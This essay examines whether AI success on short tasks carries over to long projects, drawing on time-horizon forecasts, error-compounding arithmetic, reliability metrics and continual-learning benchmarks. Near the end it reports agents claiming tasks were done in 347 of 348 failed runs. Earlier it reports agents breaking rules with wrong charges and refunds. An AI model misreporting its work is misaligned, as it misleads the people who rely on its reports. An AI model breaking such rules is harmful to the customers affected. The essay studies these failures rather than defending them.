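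The forecasters accept much of this criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift stood at 2 in August 2026, that the part of it above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and puts the automated coder in May 2028. This method avoids guessing how difficulty changes with task length. But uplift measures people working with AI, so it is only indirect evidence about projects that AI does alone.

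The argument fails if long projects require skills that short tasks don't, and working with other people may be one of them. METR (2026) points out that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most months-long tasks require collaboration. An AI's time horizon could therefore grow to months while it hardly improved at collaborative work, such as getting figures from the finance department.

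Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real internal tasks OpenAI's systems finished with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Four months is a short period, but these forecasts were too high, whereas superexponential growth should have made them too low.

### How much independence people have

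Almost every employee has a manager who assigns work and keeps the project on track. A director might ask a sales analyst for a quarterly report, for example, and would probably notice if the draft were heading in the wrong direction. Denying that AI is human-level because it needs this kind of supervision holds it to a standard that most workers don't have to meet.

This is a fair point about the standard, but it is weaker evidence about ability. Firms employ managers partly because employees' interests differ from the firm's, so an employee who has a manager might be able to work without one. Novelists, doctoral students and founders of small companies often work for years with little direction. Employees in well-run firms also tend to know what a project is for, and use that knowledge when the manager is away.

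Kwa raised the same issue about very long time horizons. A three-year time horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project if it gets the same feedback from a manager, or that it can do that person's job with no supervision. METR had no tasks that involved repeated interaction with a person, so Kwa concluded that there is no right answer about which meaning is correct.

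An AI that needs ordinary feedback could replace the analyst, but the director would still have to direct it. An AI that needs none could perhaps replace the director as well. An AI might also fit neither description. It could do three years' worth of self-contained programming and still fail at a three-week project because a colleague stopped answering its e-mails.

A fair comparison would give the person and the AI the same amount of supervision. If the director spends three hours supervising the human analyst's report and thirty supervising the agent's, the agent hasn't matched the analyst, even if the reports are equally good. The comparison should also cover more than one report, because new employees often need a lot of help at first and less as they learn the job. An AI that doesn't learn from experience may need as much help with its tenth report as with its first.

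Even if this argument succeeds, it shows only that AI can match an ordinary employee. Full automation of labour (FAOL) also includes managers' occupations, and somebody has to assign the work and keep it on track.

### Patel's change of mind

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish" about AI in the short term. AI companies were training their models in one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel thought this approach was doomed if AI was really close to learning as people do.

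Patel had also seen one expectation of carry-over fail. In a 2026 interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, Patel recalled asking three years earlier whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson had predicted that it would be just one more benchmark, and Patel now agreed.

By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives two main reasons.

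One argument for this view is that AI already appears to be speeding up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

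The other reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Cotra had suggested that a mathematician's year-long struggle with a hard conjecture might be a "real" year-long task, one that does not divide into shorter pieces. AI has now succeeded at work of this kind, so how long a task takes people is not a reliable guide to whether AI can do it.

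Patel argues that AI research suits these abilities even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and the philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. But AI companies mainly want training methods that measurably work, and they can make a lot of progress by solving well-defined problems.

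Patel only partly supports the view that competence carries over. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current AI systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could not do the job of Patel's video editor. Patel calls it naive to think that such a system could automate all white-collar work. Patel instead expects automated AI research to produce as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and expects the resulting systems to be as generally capable as people.

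That route works only if progress on measurable research goals also improves abilities that nobody has measured. Cindy Wu objects that defining good measures is most of the work of building AGI. In reply, Patel suggests several, including how well a model predicts unseen text, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. None of these measures involves months of work with other people. But GPT-6 does nearly everything better than GPT-3, so general improvement has happened before, though not yet enough for AI to do the video editor's job.

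The AI Futures Project has moved in the same direction for similar reasons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, they expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI able to replace those researchers arrives in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

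In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation, which presumably includes physical work, is 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving AI research by many orders of magnitude when the supply of computing power and real data is roughly fixed. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that it can. Their predictions for 2027 differ accordingly. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and can control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

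If Patel and Kokotajlo are right about the speed of automated research, it may matter little whether today's task skills carry over to projects, because much stronger systems would soon have whatever skills are missing. If Erdil is right, firms could spend more than a decade with AI that is excellent at bounded tasks, and much of what it can do for them would depend on how well that skill carries over to whole projects.

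## The case that errors multiply along a chain

An AI that excels at short tasks still gets some of them wrong, and a long project gives it more chances to make mistakes. If these errors multiply, AI could match people on single tasks and still fail at most projects.

### The arithmetic

An agent's *per-step reliability*, *p*, is the probability that it does a given step correctly. Suppose *p* is 95% for every step of the analyst's sales report. The agent gets the first step right 95% of the time and the second step right in 95% of those cases, so it gets both right with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Each further step multiplies this probability by 0.95. If the report is good only when every step is right, the chance of a good report after *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

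To finish a 100-step project 90% of the time, an agent must get each step right about 99.9% of the time, because the hundredth root of 0.9 is about 0.999.

| Steps | Success at 95% per step | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step | Reliability per step needed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% | 98.95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% | 99.9% |
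| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 99.99% |

To succeed as often, a project with ten times as many steps requires about a tenth as many mistakes per step. A per-step success rate means little without knowing the size of the steps, because an agent that is 95% reliable on small steps is only about 60% reliable on tasks made of ten of them. Toby Ord's model of how success falls with task length uses the same arithmetic, with minutes of work in place of steps.

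### LeCun on models that build on their own output

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, applies this arithmetic to language models. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that the model works out a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to its input. A bad choice then affects everything the model writes afterwards.

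In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) called language models that write one token at a time "doomed". He argued that if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, and that only a major redesign could fix this. The slide reappears in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025) with the added words "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun had already acknowledged in a 2024 podcast that this was a strong assumption.

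Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, works out what the formula implies. If *e* is 1%, the chance of a fully correct answer halves about every 70 tokens. If *e* is 0.1%, it halves about every 700 tokens, or roughly a page. The AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours must have written far more than a page, so either its fatal errors were much rarer than 0.1% or it corrected them.

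Under LeCun's definition of *e*, a token counts as an error only if no correct answer can follow it. A wrong total that the model later corrects isn't an error in this sense, because the answer can still be correct. This definition makes the formula hard to dispute, apart from the assumption that errors are independent. But it also makes *e* depend on how well the model corrects itself, so nobody can estimate *e* just by counting how often the model writes something false.

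In their conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that a "pure LLM" does no search. He does not count a system as a pure language model if it generates many candidate answers and uses a second network to pick the best. His original argument therefore has less force against agents with tools and checks around the model.

LeCun's current argument is more about planning. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying that almost no agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions. In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he says an agent can't be reliable without this ability, except in coding and mathematics, where reasoning is mostly manipulating symbols. If he is right, per-step reliability will stay too low in everyday work, even if it improves in mathematics. The sales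 report falls between the two. Much of it is code and spreadsheets, but an agent also has to foresee how the finance department will interpret its request.

### What the formula assumes

The formula *p*ⁿ is correct only if errors are independent, every error ruins the project, and nobody fixes any of them. Miranda lists similar assumptions and adds that the error rate must be the same at every step.

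Errors may be dependent because they share a cause. An agent might make no mistakes on nine projects out of ten, but misunderstand the data on the tenth and get half the steps wrong. It would get 95% of steps right overall and complete about 90% of its 20-step projects correctly, compared with 36% if the same number of errors fell at random. Dependence can also lower the completion rate, as when an agent makes exactly one mistake in every 20-step project. It would also get 95% of steps right, but would never complete a project correctly. Errors seem more likely to cluster in practice, which makes the formula too pessimistic. But if steps get harder as a project goes on, because there is more earlier work to keep track of, an estimate of *p* from short tests will be too high and the formula too optimistic.

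Many errors aren't fatal. The director won't reject a sales report over a badly chosen chart colour. If only one error in five is fatal, an agent with 95% per-step reliability makes a fatal error on 1% of steps and completes 82% of its 20-step projects. But small errors can add up, since a director who would forgive one rounding mistake may stop trusting a report that contains fifteen. A report can also fail with every step done correctly, if nobody noticed that a region was missing.

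Agents can also repair errors, for example by recomputing a total and finding refunds they had counted twice. Miranda describes an alternative model in which an agent is either on track or off track and, when off track, has some chance of recovering at each step. Suppose it goes off track on 5% of the steps it starts on track, and recovers on 40% of the steps it starts off track. In the long run it is on track 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05) = 89% of the time, and this figure doesn't fall as the project gets longer. Miranda proposes fitting both models to the success rates of real systems to see which describes them better.

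An agent can recover in this way only from errors it can undo. If it has already sent the wrong figures to a customer, finding the mistake two steps later may not save the project. An agent can also introduce an error by changing a figure that was right. Voting, tests and retries are all meant to fix a larger share of errors without adding many new ones.

### Equal skill at steps, unequal skill at chains

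The assumption that matters most for comparing AI with people is how often each fixes its own mistakes. Suppose a person and an AI each get 95% of steps right at the first attempt, and any mistake left unfixed ruins the project. The person catches and fixes 80% of their mistakes, perhaps by noticing that a total looks far too high compared with last quarter's, while the AI fixes only 40%.

| | Person | AI |
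|---|---|---|
| Slips per step | 5% | 5% |
| Share of slips caught | 80% | 40% |
| Uncaught slips per step | 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% | 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% |
| Success over 20 steps | 0.99²⁰ = 82% | 0.97²⁰ = 54% |
| Success over 100 steps | 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% | 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 5% |

Equal skill at single steps therefore doesn't imply equal skill at chains of them. The AI could be better at the steps and still do worse on whole projects. If it got 97% of steps right at the first attempt and caught 40% of its errors, it would finish about 70% of the 20-step projects. To match the person without catching more errors, it would have to get 98.3% of steps right at the first attempt.

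If a test gave both time to check each step, the person would score 99% and the AI 97%. Many people would call those scores about equal, although the AI would make three times as many errors.

The catch rates here are made up, so the example shows only that such a difference is possible. Some evidence suggests that checking matters for agents. In a talk about several thousand recorded agent runs, Kirgis (2025) reported that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a candidate solution. But tasks with checkable answers may also be easier in other ways, and the finding doesn't measure how often people catch errors.

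### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus responds to excitement about METR's estimate that Anthropic's model Mythos had a time horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success. Marcus considers reliability the key problem with generative AI and objects that there are no data for 95% or 99% success. His objection matters more for projects than for single tasks. If a project needs five tasks in a row, an agent that succeeds at each half the time will finish 3% of such projects. At 80% per task it will finish 33%, and at 99% it will finish 95%.

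An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails at the same tasks every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure for this, *pass^k*, which is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. This is closer to what a company wants from an agent that serves customers than the older measure, *pass@k*, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *Pass@k* suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the version that works.

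Researchers estimate both by running each task *n* times and counting the successes, *c*. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* attempts from *a*, the estimates for one task are

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and the final scores are averages over tasks. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, for example, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, while pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

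In τ-bench, an agent uses a database and a list of company rules to handle requests from a customer played by a language model. It passes if it leaves the database in the one correct state and gives the customer the necessary information. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, passed about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its average chance of passing the same task eight times in a row (pass^8) was below 25%.

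This result is also relevant to the independence assumption. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight attempts only about 2% of the time (0.61⁸). If it had always passed the same 61% of tasks and always failed the rest, it would have passed all eight attempts on 61% of them. The actual pass^8 lies between these figures, so the failures were partly concentrated in hard tasks and partly due to chance.

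Pass^k repeats one task from a fresh start, so mistakes don't carry over from one attempt to the next as they would in a chain. Yao and colleagues did find that tasks requiring more changes to the database were harder. In about a fifth of the failures they examined, the agent completed only part of the request. In one case, a customer wanted a wrong address corrected in all orders, and the agent stopped after checking one order.

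Researchers still use the measure. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate. An agent scores 1 if its attempts at each task either all succeed or all fail.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that agents have become much more capable without becoming much more reliable. They use "accuracy" for how often an agent succeeds and "reliability" for what its failures are like. An agent that always fails at the same known tasks is easier to work with than one that fails at random, because users can give those tasks to someone else.

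In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as searching the web and processing files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in them. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were in their results. From these runs they computed twelve metrics in four groups.

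| Group | What the metrics cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and cost | Low for outcomes; smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, new formats and reworded instructions | High for failures and formats; rewording still hurts many models |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matches its results | Average confidence is more accurate in recent models; agents are still poor at telling which of their answers are wrong |
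| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how much harm results | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes by taking the share of runs that succeed, doubling it, subtracting one and squaring the result. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. It also scores 1 if it fails every time, so a high score doesn't mean the agent is good at the task.

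Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months, but overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

By these measures, reliability has not kept pace with accuracy, but the choice of scale exaggerates the difference. The least reliable agent on the tracker scores 0.69 out of 1 for reliability, with an accuracy of 17%, and the most reliable scores 0.87, with an accuracy of 75%. From the first agent to the second, the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability, so reliability still lags, but by much less.

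*Discrimination* is the most worrying metric for long chains. It measures whether an agent is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Agents on the tracker score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent, with 80% accuracy, scores only 0.54. An agent that can't identify its doubtful results can't choose which to recheck, much like the AI with the low catch rate. This evidence is indirect, because the agents rated their confidence after finishing, and an agent that rates itself badly may still catch errors by running a test. Rabanser and colleagues tested no people for comparison, used one scaffold per benchmark, and left the build-up of errors over long work to future research.

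They also consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right is necessarily consistent, but current models are far from that point. Until then, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if nobody checks its work. At 99.9% accuracy per step, an agent would finish 90% of 100-step projects correctly even if it never caught a mistake, but few tests suggest that agents are that accurate at office work.

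In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unpredictable failures stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach this. They reject the forecast given by a straight line through the agents' reliability scores, which would reach 100% in about three years, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

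If the same is true of per-step reliability, the outlook for long projects is better than this suggests. Each tenfold cut in the per-step error rate lets an agent complete chains about ten times as long with the same success rate, so two cuts would take it from 10 steps to about 1,000. If these cuts came at a steady pace, the length of project that an agent can finish would grow exponentially.

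## The case that a project is more than its tasks

Some people think even an agent that never made a mistake would fall short on whole projects, because some of a project's work never appears on a list of its tasks.

Steve Newman, one of the three programmers behind the first version of Google Docs, argues in Second Thoughts that a project is more than its tasks. Writing one part of a large program produces code, but it may also give Newman a slightly better understanding of the problem, a handy way to test similar code, or doubts about the design. Twenty small doubts from different parts of the project may eventually lead to a new approach. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, those doubts never accumulate.

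The same can happen with the quarterly sales report. While cleaning the data, the analyst notices that several large customers have switched from quarterly to monthly orders. This doesn't affect the cleaning, but it changes which figures the analysis should compare. An agent told only to clean the file would hand it over without mentioning the change, and the next agent would compare the wrong figures.

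### Newman's two projects

Newman also argues that large projects need skills that small ones never require. In 2005, Newman and two friends built Writely, which later became Google Docs, in about four months, or one person-year. Some parts were difficult, such as keeping a document consistent while several people edited it. But all three could keep the whole system in their heads and dealt with problems as they arose.

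Scalyr, which Newman founded in 2011, made software for searching the huge logs that web applications produce. Its engineers put roughly 100 person-years into the software over ten years. The system ran on thousands of servers, so the engineers couldn't fix faults one at a time. Someone had to look through a month of incidents and find a single change that would prevent a category of them. Midway through, the largest customer left and new ones were hard to win. After months of discussion, the company decided that its main advantage was processing large amounts of data quickly and cheaply, which it had treated as a minor detail. It then spent several years building on that advantage.

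Newman thinks the skills that were enough for Writely would have been inadequate for Scalyr and often a hindrance. This contradicts the argument that long projects mostly repeat the skills of medium-length ones. But it is one engineer's account of two projects that differed in more than size. Finding a new strategy after losing a customer is part of running a company, and an employee could work on a very large project without ever having to do it.

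### From two hours to 100 person-years

Newman thinks AI will fully automate software engineering only when it can lead projects of about 100 person-years. To estimate when that might be, Newman extended METR's trend in time horizons. At 2,000 hours per working year, 100 person-years is 200,000 hours. That is 100,000 times as long as the two-hour tasks that the best models could then complete half the time, a gap of between 16 and 17 doublings. Sixteen doublings of seven months each take 112 months, so counting from late 2025, they would end in early 2035. Newman added a few years for getting from 50% success to full competence. If each doubling takes four months, the date is early 2031, without those added years.

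The starting point has since changed. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a METR estimate of 12 hours for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Going from 12 hours to 100 person-years takes only 14 doublings, which would last until 2034 at seven months each, or until late 2030 at four months each. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three hours in August 2025, so the pace between these two models appears even faster, at two doublings in six months.

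The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. But the interval spans less than four doublings, so the forecast depends more on the doubling time than on the exact starting point.

The forecast date depends even more on the size of project that matters. A reader who does research on language models replied to Newman that such research projects usually last three or four months and rarely more than nine. The reader expected AI to manage a medium-sized one, with two or three researchers working for three to six months, by 2028. Three researchers working for six months put in 3,000 hours. Reaching that from 12 hours takes eight doublings, which would be complete in October 2028 if each took four months.

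A sales report that takes an analyst two weeks, or 80 hours, is less than three doublings of the time horizon away. If agents still fail at such reports once their time horizons have passed 80 hours, length can't be the reason. The trend comes from self-contained tasks, so it doesn't show when AI will acquire skills that only connected work requires. Newman's extrapolation is therefore somewhat at odds with Newman's own argument, and Newman advises against taking the dates too seriously.

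### Skills that an agent could learn beforehand

Lee notes that tasks at work, unlike those in benchmarks, are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. Employers find it hard to measure how well even human workers handle these conditions, so Lee expects a growing gap between the abilities researchers can measure and the ones people care about.

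Someone who believes that competence carries over from single tasks to whole projects can reply that each of these is just another task for AI to learn. This is a good reply when the skill is much the same in every workplace.

Choosing what to do is probably such a skill. Halfway through the report, the analyst may discover that almost all the fall in revenue comes from one discontinued product. This makes the planned comparison of regions irrelevant, so a good analyst drops it and asks the director whether to look at replacement products instead. Longer projects also allow choices that shorter ones don't. Newman suggests in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* that someone with two months might spend the first two weeks trying out several approaches or taking a course, which might not make sense with only one month.

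*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill by making agents interns in a simulated company. The agents had several deadlines at once, and had to find or ask for the manuals, passwords and unwritten instructions they needed. On a set of hard tasks, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83 when the researchers gave it hints about how to proceed, so it could evidently do most of the work with guidance. GPT-4o dates from 2024, though, and newer models did much better on the main test, where the best completed 45% of tasks.

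Working with people is harder to practise in advance. If the figures from finance are late, the analyst has to decide whether to send a reminder, ask someone else or warn the director, and the best choice depends on who is late and why. Fu and colleagues tested six models, and all six scored lower when they had to seek out clues from documents and colleagues than when they had to extract information from data. Developers can train models on simulated colleagues like those in the study, but a real colleague who is busy, or who suspects that the report will make finance look bad, is harder to deal with than a simulated one who reveals a clue when asked the right question.

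The analyst also has to judge the quality of the work when nobody supplies a score. A report can have every figure right and still annoy the director because the most important one is on page nine. Newman makes a similar point about code, which may produce the correct output but be needlessly long or duplicate something the program already does, and enough code like this makes the program a mess.

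People can turn much of this judgement into explicit rules. For the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of connected professional assignments, experts wrote an average of 27 pass-or-fail criteria per assignment. A grading agent agreed with human graders on about 97% of individual criteria. Training on many such checklists might teach a model what good work usually looks like. But an expert first had to decide what mattered in each assignment, and at work making that decision is often the analyst's job.

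### Knowledge that comes only with the job

Training in advance can't supply facts that arise during the project or that only the people in one office know.

On a long project, the analyst must keep track of many such facts. Suppose the director agrees in week one to count returns by date of sale, and in week six a new file arrives that counts them by date of receipt. The analyst must remember the agreement and see that it applies. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Newman doubts that an agent can do this by keeping a large project's whole history in its context window. Longer windows are expensive, and models can't set memories aside and bring them back as people do. An agent can instead write notes or summarise its history, but it has to guess which details will matter later.

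Other knowledge exists before the project begins, but nobody has written it down. Finance may keep two revenue files, and everyone in the department may know which one the board trusts. Newman compares current models to someone on the first day of a new job, who doesn't even know whom to ask for help.

*Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes the same barrier for new software engineers and AI agents. Both guess at local conventions, break unstated rules and take up senior colleagues' time with corrections. The paper proposes that firms write this knowledge into "skills", instructions agents can load when needed. Firms can also train models on records of good work. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) cites an assistant that learned from successful support workers' conversations and spread their unwritten habits among more than 5,000 workers. Both methods work poorly without staff cooperation,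 and employees may withhold their knowledge if they expect the firm to use it against them.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that language models' lack of continual learning was the main obstacle to using them as employees.

Patel had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for the podcast's short, self-contained language tasks, such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips to post. Patel rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. Human editors became very good at such work by noticing their own mistakes and what the audience liked. With a model, Patel could only keep rewriting the instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong.

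The models did learn within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, their suggestions for the next ones improved, but they lost what they had learned when the session ended. Session summaries didn't fully solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel because its summary had left out the reason for the change.

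Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Two Anthropic researchers had told Patel that even then, companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each kind of task. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for invoices. Patel gave the same odds that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, but has since come to expect faster progress.

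One *AI 2027* author replied that a crude form of continual learning might come much sooner. Developers could retrain a model every week, and eventually every day, partly on data from its work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought such retraining was not fundamentally different from human learning. In Greenblatt's view, people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models do this worse because they judge their own work less well and need more examples, but they are improving at both.

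Greenblatt also doubted that learning was usually the main obstacle. In mid-2025, agents did worse at software engineering than people who were given three hours, and nobody learns much about a job in three hours. This objection was strong at the time but has weakened as agents have improved. METR's human times come from programmers who don't know the code. An agent that matches them on 12-hour tasks has caught up with newcomers, so experience now accounts for more of people's remaining advantage.

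Newman sees practical problems with retraining. When developers train a model by letting it attempt a task and adjusting it after a success or failure, it gets roughly one bit of information per attempt, or one bit a month for month-long projects. Combining what different copies have learned may not work, and a copy that had worked as an accountant would first have to forget its clients' secrets. In December 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that matching people might take another five to ten years.

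### Whether agents improve with experience

Several groups tested this in 2026. They mostly left the model unchanged, so agents could learn only from what their scaffolds kept, such as full records, notes or saved procedures.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the same series of problems with and without experience from earlier problems in the series. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names, and scores higher the fewer queries it needs. The researchers report the gain from experience as a share of the largest possible gain. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

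The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept its whole history in the context window, gained an average of 25.4% across six fields. The same model gained 18.2% when it had to keep notes instead. Results varied greatly by field. Claude Code gained 65% at predicting sales, while no agent learned much from a series of epidemiological studies.

Newer models learn well in some settings. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with college students on 20 text games whose rules the players had to discover. In one game, players earn promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. Agents played each game five or ten times. GPT-6 Astra's average score rose by 24 points between its early and late attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 23. The top student in each game, chosen by peak score from 21 to 30 players, improved by 22 points on average. These students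 still had a higher average peak score than Opus 5.5, 84 points to 80.

Agents can therefore learn from experience about as much as strong human players, at least when they get a clear score after every attempt. But office tasks change from one attempt to the next. Next quarter's report, for example, will have new figures and perhaps a new director. When Li and colleagues changed the characters or layout between attempts but kept the rules, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast as it did without those changes. Claude Opus 5 improved only about 14% more slowly, so stronger models may be better at separating a general lesson from the details.

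Experience often makes agents worse when they have no reliable scores to learn from. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang et al., 2026) gave agents a stream of coding, research and customer-service tasks and let them draw lessons from their own assessments of their work. Many did worse than the same model with no memory. GPT-5.4 averaged 45.8% without memory and between 42.4% and 50.4% with it, depending on the memory method and the order of tasks. The tasks also had less in common than repeated attempts at one game, so there was less to learn.

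Fu and colleagues' simulated interns did slightly worse on their second day, despite receiving feedback on the first. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.42 to 0.36 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33. The interns often failed at different points on the second day, so the lessons from the first didn't apply. *Synergy* (2026) reports the opposite for an agent that stores its experience. The agent's scores rose steadily over repeated passes through two software benchmarks, and in one case more than doubled. But each pass repeated the same problems, so the gains may not carry over to new work, such as the next quarter's report.

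The *Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to an office job. It has 120 series of five assignments in 89 professional roles, and later assignments build on earlier ones. In one series, an agent lists the bug fixes that a computer chip needs, uses the list to diagnose a fault, and eventually writes a notice to customers. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, could revise each assignment once after feedback. It passed the first assignment in 86% of the series but completed all five in only 23%. If it had passed every assignment as often as the first, it would have completed 47% (0.86⁵). Since later assignments are harder by design, the shortfall doesn't prove that the agent failed to learn. To test that, researchers would need to compare these results with runs in which they wipe the agent's memory before each series.

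Experience can also mislead when the work changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail program, then gave them a similar task. In some runs, they changed a detail of the program between the two tasks without announcing it, such as whether priority 1 meant the highest or the lowest. When the documentation didn't explain the detail, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with up-to-date experience and only 23% with outdated experience.

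Xu and colleagues found that complete documentation didn't solve the problem, because experienced agents rarely looked at it. The agents repeated what had worked before, and in 347 of 348 failed runs they reported that the task was done. They had this weakness whether their experience was stored as conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes or saved skills. Telling them about the update barely helped. Having them check the result after each change worked, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model. The study tested six models, none of them among the strongest. It didn't test people, who also tend to stick with methods they know.

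## The case that firms will rearrange the work around AI

A firm that wants a quarterly sales report can have AI fetch the data and draft the text, and keep an analyst for the parts AI does badly. People who hold this view expect AI to change office work a great deal even if no system ever takes a report from request to acceptance on its own. The important questions for the firm are which steps AI does well, where those steps fall in the project, and how much human work remains around them.

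### The O-ring model

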